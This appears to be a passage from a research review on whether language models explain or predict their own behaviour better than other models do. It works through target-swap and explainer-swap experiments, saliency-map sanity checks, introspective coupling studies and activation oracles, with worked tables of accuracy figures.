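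Target B is easier to predict, so the explainer for A may have information specific to A even though it does better on B than on its own target. This explainer is also more skilled in general, so its 14-point lead over the explainer for B on target A doesn't show that it has much of that information.

The *matched advantage* uses all four scores:

matched advantage = average score of matched pairs − average score of mismatched pairs

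Here the matched pairs average 80% and the mismatched pairs average 76%, so the advantage is 4 points. To see why this works, we can split each score in the way that Cronbach split people's answers:

score = overall average + explainer's skill + target's ease + remainder

Each explainer appears in one matched pair and one mismatched pair, so its skill adds the same amount to both averages and cancels when we subtract one from the other. Each target's difficulty cancels in the same way. In the table, the overall average is 78%, the explainer for A is 5 points above average, and target A is 5 points harder than average. Skill and difficulty alone would give 78% for both matched pairs, and 88% and 68% for the mismatched ones. The real scores are 2 points higher for the matched pairs and 2 points lower for the mismatched ones, which gives the 4-point advantage.

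The same calculation works for any number of targets if every explainer is scored on every target. It also assumes that an explainer's skill and a target's ease add together, which is not true when scores are near 100%. A skilled explainer can't score much higher than others on a very easy target. If this limit lowers a mismatched score, the advantage will look too large.

### What the advantage can and can't show

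An advantage of zero means explainers predict their own targets no better than they predict each other's, after adjusting for how skilled each explainer is and how easy each target is to predict. They may still be useful in practice, as the common-error predictor was for both A and B.

A positive advantage can come from knowing only each target's most common answer. Suppose A answers "yes" to 70% of questions and B to 30%. If the explainer for A always predicts "yes" and the explainer for B always predicts "no", each scores 70% on its own target and 30% on the other. The matched advantage is 40 points, although neither explainer uses the questions. Researchers should subtract the advantage that comes from always predicting each target's most common answer.

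The test is weak when the targets are very similar, because an explainer's scores on them can differ only on questions the targets answer differently. If two near-copies disagree on 20 of 1,000 questions, an explainer that predicts its own target correctly on 78% of those 20 will score only about 1 percentage point higher on it than on the copy. Chance alone could easily produce most of that difference.

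Very different targets cause the opposite problem. A model may predict itself better than it predicts others simply because it resembles itself most. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to remove this effect using 21 open models. They measured which of two sentences each model gave a higher probability, and also asked each model which sentence was better English. Then they compared every model's stated preferences with every model's measured ones. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

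The researchers looked at 294 sentence pairs, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed. Models' stated preferences matched their near-twins' probabilities about as well as their own. After the analysis accounted for how similar the models were to each other, a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. The results were the same when models chose between two possible next words, even in nonsense text with no right answer. But the stated preferences poorly predicted any model's probabilities, with correlations no higher than 0.25 on the grammar test. None of the models had been trained to describe itself, and such training might produce an advantage.

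### Replacing the target's weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already tried a drastic version of the target swap on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They tested methods that produce maps highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network's output. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, ran each method again on the same image and compared the two maps. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned.

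"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output layer, until none of the original weights were left. In a separate test, it randomised single layers and left the rest alone. The simplest method, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output, produced very different maps after randomisation. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, even when the whole network was random.

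Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a neural network. An edge detector is the visual counterpart of the answer-key predictor. The outline of a bird probably matters to any network that recognises birds, so tracing it gives a plausible map for all of them.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

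Later work questioned whether failing this test shows that a method is bad. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when an image contains a single centred object, the correct map may highlight that object for both a trained network and a random one. They built images that paired objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but consider the test too weak to show which methods are better.

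In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that a method can pass these checks by producing random noise, since two maps of noise will have nothing in common. They also argue that an accurate map should sometimes stay partly the same. If only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers remain unresponsive to the same things as before, such as the surface of a lake. And in networks with connections that skip layers, the outputs before and after randomising a layer can remain closely correlated. In such cases, the altered target is too similar to the original to require a completely new explanation. (The lead author is Alexander Binder, not Felix Binder, who led *Looking Inward*.)

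Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature in words and used the description to try to recognise where the feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap between trained and random networks was clearest for the smallest models and narrowed for larger ones.

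This result differs from the one for images because the scores were similar but the explanations may not have been. Each autoencoder was trained on its own network, and a feature in a random network may respond to one particular word. Heap and colleagues found that random networks' features tended to respond to one word or a few, while trained networks' features became less tied to single words in later layers. A high score can therefore mean that a description fits a feature, even if the feature has nothing to do with what the network learned.

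A random network is also a poor comparison when testing predictors of a model's answers. If the new target guesses at random on two-option questions, the answer-key predictor's score will fall from 85% on A to 50%, even though the predictor has no information specific to A. A fairer comparison would use another competent model, or the same model with its behaviour changed in a limited way.

### Retraining a model that predicts itself

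Binder and colleagues altered a target in this way in 2024. They first trained GPT-4o to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character. They then trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how GPT-4o answered. This second round included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour.

In one example, the prompt asks which country comes next after France, Japan and Portugal. The model answered "Somalia" before the second round of training and "China" afterwards. The retrained model would predict "o" as the second character of its answer if it were still predicting its old behaviour, and "h" if its predictions had changed along with its answers.

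On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the retrained model predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. The model could not have learned the new predictions by memorising facts about itself from the first round, because those facts described the old behaviour. But the two figures add up to 57.1%, so the model predicted neither behaviour on at least two-fifths of the prompts.

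This is also only one row of a target-swap table, since the same model predicted both the old and the new behaviour. The 13.7-point difference could therefore partly reflect how easy each behaviour was to predict. Scoring the model from before the second round on both behaviours would have helped to show how much of the difference came from this.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. On one test, models' reports about themselves became more accurate after self-prediction training, but so did predictions from a baseline that used the average behaviour of several models without querying the model in question. Training had made each model's behaviour more typical of the group, which made it easier to predict from general knowledge. Only the improvement beyond the baseline's could be specific to the model.

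Binder and colleagues checked whether self-prediction training had simply made behaviour less varied. They chose prompts so that answers were about equally varied before and after training, and their results held. However, answers can be just as varied as before and still be closer to what most models would give.

Another way to avoid the problem is to give the target behaviour that nobody could guess. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately. Nobody could work out random weights from general knowledge, so the reports contained information specific to the target. However, the models may have stored that information during training instead of observing their own choices as they made them.

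### Explanations that follow a changing target

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied a target that changes during explanation training. Researchers usually collect a model's behaviour once, turn it into explanations and train the model on them. But the training also changes the model's behaviour, so by the end the explanations describe how the model behaved before training.

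Their main target was Qwen3-8B. They trained it to say whether and how its response would change if a particular *cue* were removed from the prompt. They used three tasks.

- **Exam hints.** The prompt is a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model says what it would answer without the hint.
- **Moral judgements.** The prompt is a story from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue is an instruction that frames the story, and the model says whether its verdict would change without it.
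- **Refusals.** The prompt is a harmless or harmful request, and the cue gives the user a role, such as a certified sex-education teacher. The model says whether it would refuse without that information.

The training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = explanation error + λ × behavioural drift

The explanation error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct explanation. Behavioural drift measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original Qwen, using the same kind of formula that Mills and colleagues used to score predictions. λ sets how heavily the training penalises drift, and was 1 in the main experiments. Guo and colleagues call the use of this penalty "regularization".

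The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. Guo and colleagues could therefore score the retrained Qwen's explanations against two targets, the original Qwen and the retrained one. In all three tasks, the explanations fitted the retrained Qwen better, even though every explanation in the training data described the original. Where the two targets required different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, showed the same effect on the exam questions.

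### Was the new behaviour easier to explain?

To test the possibility that the GPT-4o experiment had left open, Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the original Qwen on the retrained Qwen's behaviour and explanations. If the new behaviour were easier to explain, this copy should have learned it especially well. The table shows the results for exam hints.

| Explainer | Training explanations describe | Scored against | Exact matches |
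|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Qwen | Original Qwen | Original Qwen | 78.5% |
| Second copy | Retrained Qwen | Retrained Qwen | 78.5% |
| Retrained Qwen | Original Qwen | Retrained Qwen | about 88% |

The new behaviour was no easier to learn than the old. The retrained Qwen explained its own behaviour better than the second copy explained it, although only the second copy had trained on explanations of that behaviour. The second copy also explained its own new behaviour better than the behaviour it had been trained to explain.

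The model predicted accurately both when removing the hint changed its answer and when it didn't. It scored above 88% on each by a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, so it also wasn't always predicting the same thing, such as "no change".

The entire gap between 78.5% and 88% comes from questions where the old and new explanations differ. That gap and the 79% figure together suggest that the explanations differ on roughly one test question in six.

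### When explanations stop following the target

Without the penalty on drift, the explanations instead fitted the original Qwen better than the retrained one. The retrained model's behaviour had also moved much further from the original's. By the end of training on exam hints, it matched the original on about 54% of examples, compared with about 86% with the penalty.

Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations follow the current model's behaviour only if the training explanations remain mostly true of it. The model can then do well in training by describing what it would do now. If its behaviour drifts too far from the original model's, describing itself no longer works, and it has to learn the original's behaviour separately.

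One experiment tested this by replacing the fixed explanations with new ones at every step, so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. When at least 70% agreed, the resulting explanations followed the current model. At 60% or below, they became inaccurate for both the current model and the original. The model's behaviour had drifted about equally far from the original in every case, so the difference came from how many of the replacement explanations fitted the current model.

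Other results fit this account less well. Raising the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, made the behaviour drift further, yet widened the gap in favour of the current model. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, the gap disappeared unless that set was large enough, even though behaviour drifted less than in full training. Guo and colleagues treat these results as evidence that another factor is involved.

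Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on explanations from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. They replaced a growing share of Qwen's training explanations with Llama's, while still penalising any drift from Qwen's original behaviour. Even when every explanation came from Llama, the trained model's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's behaviour, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

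The 53% is well below the 70% that seemed necessary in the other experiment. That experiment used a learning rate five times as high, because wrong explanations did little damage at the usual rate. The 70% threshold therefore looks specific to that set-up.

### Is the model just answering the question again?

A simple mechanism could produce these results. When asked what it would answer without a hint, the model could ignore the hint, work out its answer as usual and report it. If that answer differs from the hinted one, the model could say that removing the hint would change its response. Its explanations would then change whenever its behaviour did, without any stored knowledge of its own tendencies. Binder and colleagues propose much the same mechanism for their results and call it *self-simulation*.

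The best test of this idea used questions with no right answers. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen the usual explanation training and also trained it to give arbitrary answers to questions about imaginary science, such as how to label a "sorvian crystal specimen". They never trained it to explain those answers, but it still correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 90.5% of the time. A Qwen that hadn't been trained on the arbitrary answers predicted the trained model's behaviour only at chance level.

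On nonsense questions that were not used in training, it was right 79.8% of the time. The model followed whatever hint it was given on these questions, so the hard part was saying which option it would have chosen without one. General knowledge would be little help with that, but working out its own answer would help.

The weaker result for refusals also fits, because a model can often choose an option letter in a single step, but whether it refuses depends on a whole written response. Binder and colleagues likewise found that models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

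Guo and colleagues used *activation patching* to look for more direct evidence inside the model. They took two exam questions with the same hint, chosen so that removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. Then they copied the model's internal activity from one question into the other, one layer and word position at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the answer and the explanation. If the answer and explanation rely on the same internal computation, the copies that most affect the answer should also most affect the explanation.

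The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the retrained Qwen, 0.53 in the version trained without the drift penalty, and 0.20 in the original.

These figures concern the answer the model gives with the hint present. If the model reuses its hint-free answer, patches that change that answer should also change the explanation. The explanation changed only when the copied activity came from the question where the hint mattered, and the effects were smaller. This test was noisier because the two prompts no longer shared the words being patched, so the most important part of the mechanism remains uncertain.

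*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how easily such experiments can overstate a shared mechanism. In one test, changing the internal activity that seemed to represent a misleading hint clearly affected a model's explanation, but the same procedure fitted to scrambled hint labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. Some of the correlation in Qwen could similarly come from places in the network that affect almost any output. The much lower figures for the other two versions suggest that these places don't account for all of it. Copying activity between questions on which the hint has the same effect would show how much they do account for.

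The version trained without the penalty gave explanations that fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. This shows that a model doesn't always explain itself by answering the question again, since that would have made the explanations follow the new behaviour. Training can also teach a model a separate account of how it used to behave.

Reusing an answer doesn't make an explanation less specific to the target, since the answer comes from the target. But such an explanation shows what the model would do without the hint, not how the hint had its effect. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that simulates itself has privileged access, but argue that this falls short of monitoring its own internal states. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models can do such monitoring.

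It also limits what such a model can explain. The Qwen trained entirely on Llama's explanations had in effect been trained to explain Llama, but its explanations still followed its own behaviour more closely than Llama's. Its behaviour matched the original Llama's on only about 55% of examples, so anyone who used it to explain Llama would often have got an explanation of Qwen.

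## Does a model explain itself better than an equally trained outsider?

If a model can draw on its own workings when it explains its behaviour, it should do better than another model trained on the same records of that behaviour. The explainer swap tests this. Experimenters train two explainers on identical data about a target model. One is a copy of the target, and the other, the outsider, is a different model. Both then explain or predict the target's behaviour on new questions.

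Training the outsider on the same data as the target makes the comparison fair. An untrained outsider could lose simply because it had never seen the target's habits, which anyone can learn from a list of past answers. If the target still explains itself better after this training, that is evidence of privileged access.

As with a target swap, the experimenters need to run the test in both directions. The target's average lead across both directions is the matched advantage from the previous section, in which differences in skill cancel out.

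### What a tie can mean

A tie between the model and the outsider counts against privileged access, but it doesn't show whether they learned about the target or only about the task. We can test this by adding a third explainer, a copy of the outsider trained on a different target's records. In the earlier example, target A made 60 errors that B also made and 90 that B did not. Suppose A and the two outsiders all predict A's answers to another 1,000 questions of the same kind.

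| What the explainers have learned | A, trained on A's records | Outsider, trained on A's records | Outsider, trained on B's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The errors that A and B share | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Some of the errors particular to one target | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| The same, but A also foresees the rest of its own errors | 94% | 90% | 80% |

A ties with the outsider in the first two rows. In the first row, the outsider scores the same whether it studied A's records or B's, so the explainers have learned only what A and B have in common. In the second, the outsider scores 10 points lower if it studied B's records, so it must have learned something specific to A from A's records. A does better than the outsider only in the third row, where it predicts all 90 of its own errors and the outsider predicts 50.

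Zeng and colleagues make a similar point about training data. If another model's records work as well as the target's own, general patterns may be enough to do the task.

### Predicting short answers

Binder and colleagues ran the swap with GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They showed a model a prompt, such as the start of a Wikipedia sentence or a list of animals to continue, and asked about a property of the answer it would give. The model might have to name the answer's second character, or say whether it would choose the option that makes more money. They asked about a property because a model asked for the answer itself could have ignored the question and just continued the prompt. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

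Each explainer trained on about 30,000 examples from six datasets, and the test used six others. The table shows the results for one pair.

| Explainer | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the outsider did, by 16.7 points for Llama and 12.8 for GPT-4o, an average matched advantage of about 14.8 points. GPT-4o was generally more capable than Llama, so ability can't explain why it predicted Llama so much worse than Llama predicted itself. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. Binder and colleagues suspect it was too weak to work out an answer and then a property of that answer in a single step.

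The outsiders seem to have learned little from all those examples. Before any training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always giving the most common answer. After training on GPT-4o's records, Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. An outsider can learn from records that GPT-4o often names certain animals, but not which animal it will add to a list that neither model has seen.

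More data would probably not have helped. In a separate check, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

The models also had information about themselves that their training data did not contain. For each prompt, the data gave only the property of the model's most likely answer, not that answer's probability. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated model should give "a" a probability of 70%. On this kind of task, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 8.7 points for a model trained on its own behaviour, 21.3 for an outsider with the same training, and 23.0 without that training.

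The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Both scores were far above the 50% baseline, so the models had learned something useful, but it could have been how models in general respond to a challenge. Binder and colleagues give this comparison in one direction only, so Llama could still have had a small self-advantage that GPT-4o's greater skill concealed.

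### Explaining the effect of a change

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain the effects of two kinds of change. In the first, the target had answered an exam question with a hint, and the explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and if so, to what.

The second used activation patching. For example, while the target completed "Paris is the capital of", the experimenters might replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to say whether the answer would change, for instance from France to Italy, and what the resulting answer would be. An explanation counted as an exact match only if both parts were right.

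The target stayed fixed throughout, so a model explaining "itself" here is a trained copy explaining the original.

| Change | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 25.3 points |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 7.1 points |
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 9.9 points |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 6.9 points |

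The matched advantage is 16.2 points for hints and 8.4 for patching. The advantage on hints is more than three times as large when the target is Qwen as when it is Llama.

Part of that difference may come from the hints. Qwen's hint gave an answer outright, as in "The answer is B". Llama's gave the answer to a "previous, unrelated question", so the two targets were doing slightly different tasks.

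Neither model did this well before training. Qwen's explanations of hints were exact matches only 8.9% of the time, and Llama's 8.1%. In only 8.6% of cases, Qwen said that removing the hint would change its answer, although the experimenters had chosen the questions so that it would in about half.

Li and colleagues also scored the yes-or-no part alone, on a scale of 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed changes and false alarms. Qwen beat the outsider by 16.5 points, but Llama's lead was only 2.9. Most of Llama's advantage therefore came from naming the answer it would have given without the hint. A study that tested only whether the answer would change could easily have missed this advantage.

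### When a relative does just as well

In Li and colleagues' third task, the explainer had to describe what a direction in the target's internal activity represents. If a direction is active on the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, a good description would be "city names". The explainer received the direction as if it were a word in its prompt. Most of the directions were features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4.1-mini judged how well each description matched an existing description.

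In a harder test, the explainers described the target's whole activity at one word of ordinary text, an input unlike anything in their training. Each description was scored on how well it predicted where similar activity would occur. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
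| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained translation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target, Llama-3.1-8B, did no better on features than its two closest relatives. One is the earlier model Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture, and the other is the target's own Instruct version, which had further training to follow instructions. When the researchers repeated the test with Gemma-2-9B as the target, its Instruct version scored 57.1, Gemma-2-9B itself scored only 43.5, and the unrelated Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5.

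This looks more like a shared internal format than privileged access in the strict sense, where only the target has the information. Li and colleagues compared each explainer's activity with the target's on the same text. By one measure, the similarity was about 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the Instruct version and close to zero for Qwen. Explainers whose activity was more similar to the target's generally gave better descriptions.

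The two rows for Llama-3.1-70B help show that the format matters. This model is much larger than the target, so it needs a translation layer to convert the target's activity into its own format. In one version, the layer started with random values and learned during the explanation training. In the other, the researchers first trained the layer to turn the target's activity into the activity the larger model would have had on the same text.

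That preparation cut the 70B model's deficit from 12.3 points to 2.1 on features and from 37.1 to 15.9 on whole activity, so much of its apparent disadvantage came from trouble reading its input.

A shared format also makes learning faster. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final score on the four measures, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66%. An outsider with a small training set can therefore seem to lack access when it mostly needs more training on the format.

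Format seems to matter less for patching. Li and colleagues trained some explainers without showing them the activity that the patch inserted. Qwen's score for explaining itself fell from 64.0% to 59.9%, still 5.8 points above Llama's score for explaining Qwen with the activity. When Llama was the target, its remaining lead was 3.5 points. So roughly half or more of the advantage remained even though only the outsider received the activity. In the hint task, where the advantage was largest, the explainers received only text.

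### Comparing a model with its near-twins

If related models can do as well as the target, an explainer swap between unrelated models can't show that an advantage belongs to the target alone. In their study of grammar, described in the previous section, Song and colleagues raised this objection to Binder's results.

For every pair of models, they correlated model A's stated preferences with the preferences in model B's probabilities. In simplified form, their analysis then fits

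correlation = constant + b × similarity of A and B + c × (1 if A and B are the same model, otherwise 0)

Here b is the benefit of the explainer being similar to the target model, and c is any extra benefit of being the same model. If Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B could each predict the other as well as itself, b would be positive and c about zero. Privileged access would make c positive.

Song and colleagues found no evidence that a model explains itself better than a closely related model does. When they grouped pairs of models by how closely related they were, only unrelated pairs differed significantly from a model paired with itself. The models were able to answer the questions, since all of them judged grammar better than chance.

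*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on a failure to find an effect, which is weaker than evidence that the effect is absent. The paper also suggests that a model may use different knowledge to interpret a sentence than to produce one. If so, a question about whether a sentence is grammatical may not be a request for the model's own probabilities, and the model could answer it well without introspecting.

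These results don't contradict Binder's, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to describe themselves, and Binder's models also did poorly before such training. Neither team trained a near-twin to predict the target's short answers. If a near-twin did as well as the target, the advantage would come from similarity, as it apparently did for Llama's features.

### Where the advantage disappears

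Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models as Li's group and found that each model explained itself about as well as the other model explained it. They trained each explainer on 23,944 examples and tested it on about 1,400 or 1,500 claims. Each claim was that a certain edit to a prompt would change how often the target did something, and the explainer only had to answer yes or no.

The behaviours varied widely and came mostly from real conversations. In one case, another target model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the experimenters changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love".

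All four trained explainers matched Claude Opus 4.8 or came close, though Opus had not trained on either target and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. Task knowledge could plausibly explain the similar results, since a capable model could do just as well without any records of the target. These results don't prove that, because the two smaller models may have learned from the records what Opus could work out without them.

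The third explainer from the start of this section would help settle this without any new training. Karvonen and colleagues already have a Llama trained on claims about Llama. They could score it on the claims about Qwen and compare it with the Llama trained on claims about Qwen. If the two did equally well, the second had learned nothing specific to Qwen from its training.

Training might also have hidden an advantage by changing Qwen's behaviour, because the test scored the trained Qwen's predictions against the original Qwen's behaviour. So the researchers trained another Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Its predictions were no better, which makes it less likely that a change in behaviour hid an advantage.

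Zeng and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. They trained explainers to estimate how likely an edit was to change a target's answer, then had models explain each other. Qwen could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model had an advantage in explaining itself. Zeng and colleagues conclude that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is the target.

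But Qwen's success on Llama doesn't rule out an advantage for self-explanation, because Qwen was the stronger explainer. As in the previous section's example, the more skilled explainer can explain both targets better even when the matched advantage is positive.

One of Zeng's training examples shows why general ability helps so much. The question was whether two statements about mathematical groups were true, and an edit to it made the first statement false. GPT-OSS-20B worked out the right answer to both versions and, because they differed, put the chance of a changed answer at 0.8. The same method would work for predicting any model that can do the mathematics.

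### Borrowed explanations

Mayne and colleagues replaced a target's explanation of its answer to a question with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. A predictor from a third family then used the borrowed explanation to guess the target's answer to a related question. The table compares the normalized gain (NSG) from the target's own explanations with the gain from borrowed ones. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

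| Target's family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with a borrowed explanation | Share of the gain that a borrowed explanation gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The target's own explanation was better than a borrowed one in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. But borrowed explanations gave about nine tenths of the same gain. Based on how often predictors were right without any explanation, the target's own explanation led to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred than a borrowed one.

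The borrowed explanations described a different model's reasons, so they could help only where those reasons also applied to the target or where they helped the predictor in some other way. For example, a borrowed explanation may persuade the predictor that the target will keep its first answer. The weaker predictors expected far too many changes, as described in an earlier section, so almost any argument for the original answer might have improved their scores.

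The target's own explanation might also be slightly better for an ordinary reason. Most of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a model explaining itself can draw on text that an outsider can't see. The Gemma models don't reason in this way, and they had the smallest lead, at 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues take this remaining lead as evidence of introspection.

However, they also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. When it came first, the target's own explanation was in its context as it answered, and may have helped produce the answer.

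This swap measures task knowledge better than it tests privileged access, because the outsiders were not trained on the target's behaviour. At most about a tenth of the gain depended on having the target's own explanation.

### Why do the results disagree?

Li's group and Karvonen's used the same two models and reached opposite conclusions. A mismatch in internal format can't explain the disagreement, because the explainers received only text in both Li's hint task and Karvonen's claims. Differences in skill can't explain it either, since both groups ran the swap in both directions.

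Karvonen and colleagues say that the effect may be fragile, as the missing advantage in Binder's "Are you sure?" test suggests, or that their task may have been too broad for the amount of training. On the second view, an explainer has to learn how the target tends to behave before it can benefit from any special access. A model can fairly quickly learn how hints work, but 24,000 examples may not be enough when the behaviours range from coding errors to the plots of stories.

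The total number of examples probably isn't the whole problem. Binder's explainers showed a large advantage after training on about 30,000, which is not many more. If breadth is what matters, the gap between the target and the outsider should grow as both train on more examples of varied behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues could test this by repeating their experiment with training sets of several sizes.

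Self-simulation fits more of the results. As the previous section described, it works best for answers that a model can produce in a single step, such as an option letter or the next animal in a list. A comedy that might turn dark is far too long to produce that way. Predicting a reaction to "Are you sure?" also takes more than one step, since the model has to work out its first answer and then its reply to the challenge.

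Self-simulation would also explain how Binder's models could estimate probabilities that were missing from their training data, because a model that works out its own answer has some information about the other answers it nearly gave.

The same habit of self-simulation could make outsiders worse. Binder and colleagues asked their outsiders about "your" answer, even though the correct reply described the target's answer. An outsider that simulates itself will be right only when it happens to agree with the target. Binder and colleagues expected the large number of training examples to overcome this, and their early experiments supported that.

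But when Guo and colleagues trained Qwen entirely on Llama's explanations, it still described itself better than it described Llama. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on 53% of examples in that experiment. Li's outsiders scored 58.1% and 56.7% on a similar task, not much more than they might have scored by describing themselves. If they were describing themselves, part of the gap between the target and the outsider comes from the outsider simulating the wrong model.

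Self-simulation still doesn't explain why Zeng's group found an advantage for Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B but not for Qwen and Llama. Zeng's models could also write out their reasoning before answering, which gives a strong outsider time to solve the problem and makes a quick internal simulation less useful.

Two experiments would separate these accounts better than another comparison of unrelated models. The first would keep only those of Karvonen's varied claims about behaviours that show in the first word of a response, such as answering "yes" or "no". If the self-simulation account is right, the target's advantage should return, even with equal training. The second would repeat Li's hint task with Llama-3-8B as the outsider and Llama-3.1-8B as the target. A tie would mean that a close relative can simulate the target about as well as the target can simulate itself.

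## Do explainers that read activations report on the model or on its input?

The explainers in the previous section mostly worked from text. Some researchers instead give the explainer the target's *activations*, the numbers that the target computes internally as it processes a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, produces 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its 32 layers. Activations come from the target, but they also contain information about the text it is processing. An explainer that can recover this text can use its own knowledge to answer questions about the text, so its answers may not describe the target.

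### How to ask a question about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. Suppose the target reads a film review. The researchers save its activations from one layer, then write a prompt for the explainer containing a placeholder for each saved activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the explainer processes each placeholder, they add the target's activation to the explainer's own:

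new activation = explainer's activation + length of explainer's activation × (target's activation / length of target's activation)

The division keeps only the direction of the target's activation, and the multiplication gives it the same length as the explainer's. If the explainer's activation has length 10 and the target's has length 200, the target's shrinks to 10 before the two are added.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target and trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions the target received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the ones the activations came from, which trains it directly to recover text.

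Two earlier methods work similarly. *Patchscopes* inserts one activation into a model that has had no special training and gives that model a prompt such as "The official currency of". *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) trains the explainer on questions and gives it the activations for the whole text.

In one test of LIT, the target read the phrase "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The explainer named the New Zealand fifty-cent coin when asked for the official currency, and the New Zealand dollar when asked for the monetary unit. The first answer repeats the input, and the second requires only the words "New Zealand" and general knowledge.

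### Random labels as a control

Researchers had a version of this problem with probes, the simple classifiers that Ashuach and colleagues trained on activations. A probe might identify nouns and verbs accurately because the target's activations encode grammar, or because the probe itself has learned which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell which explanation is right in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

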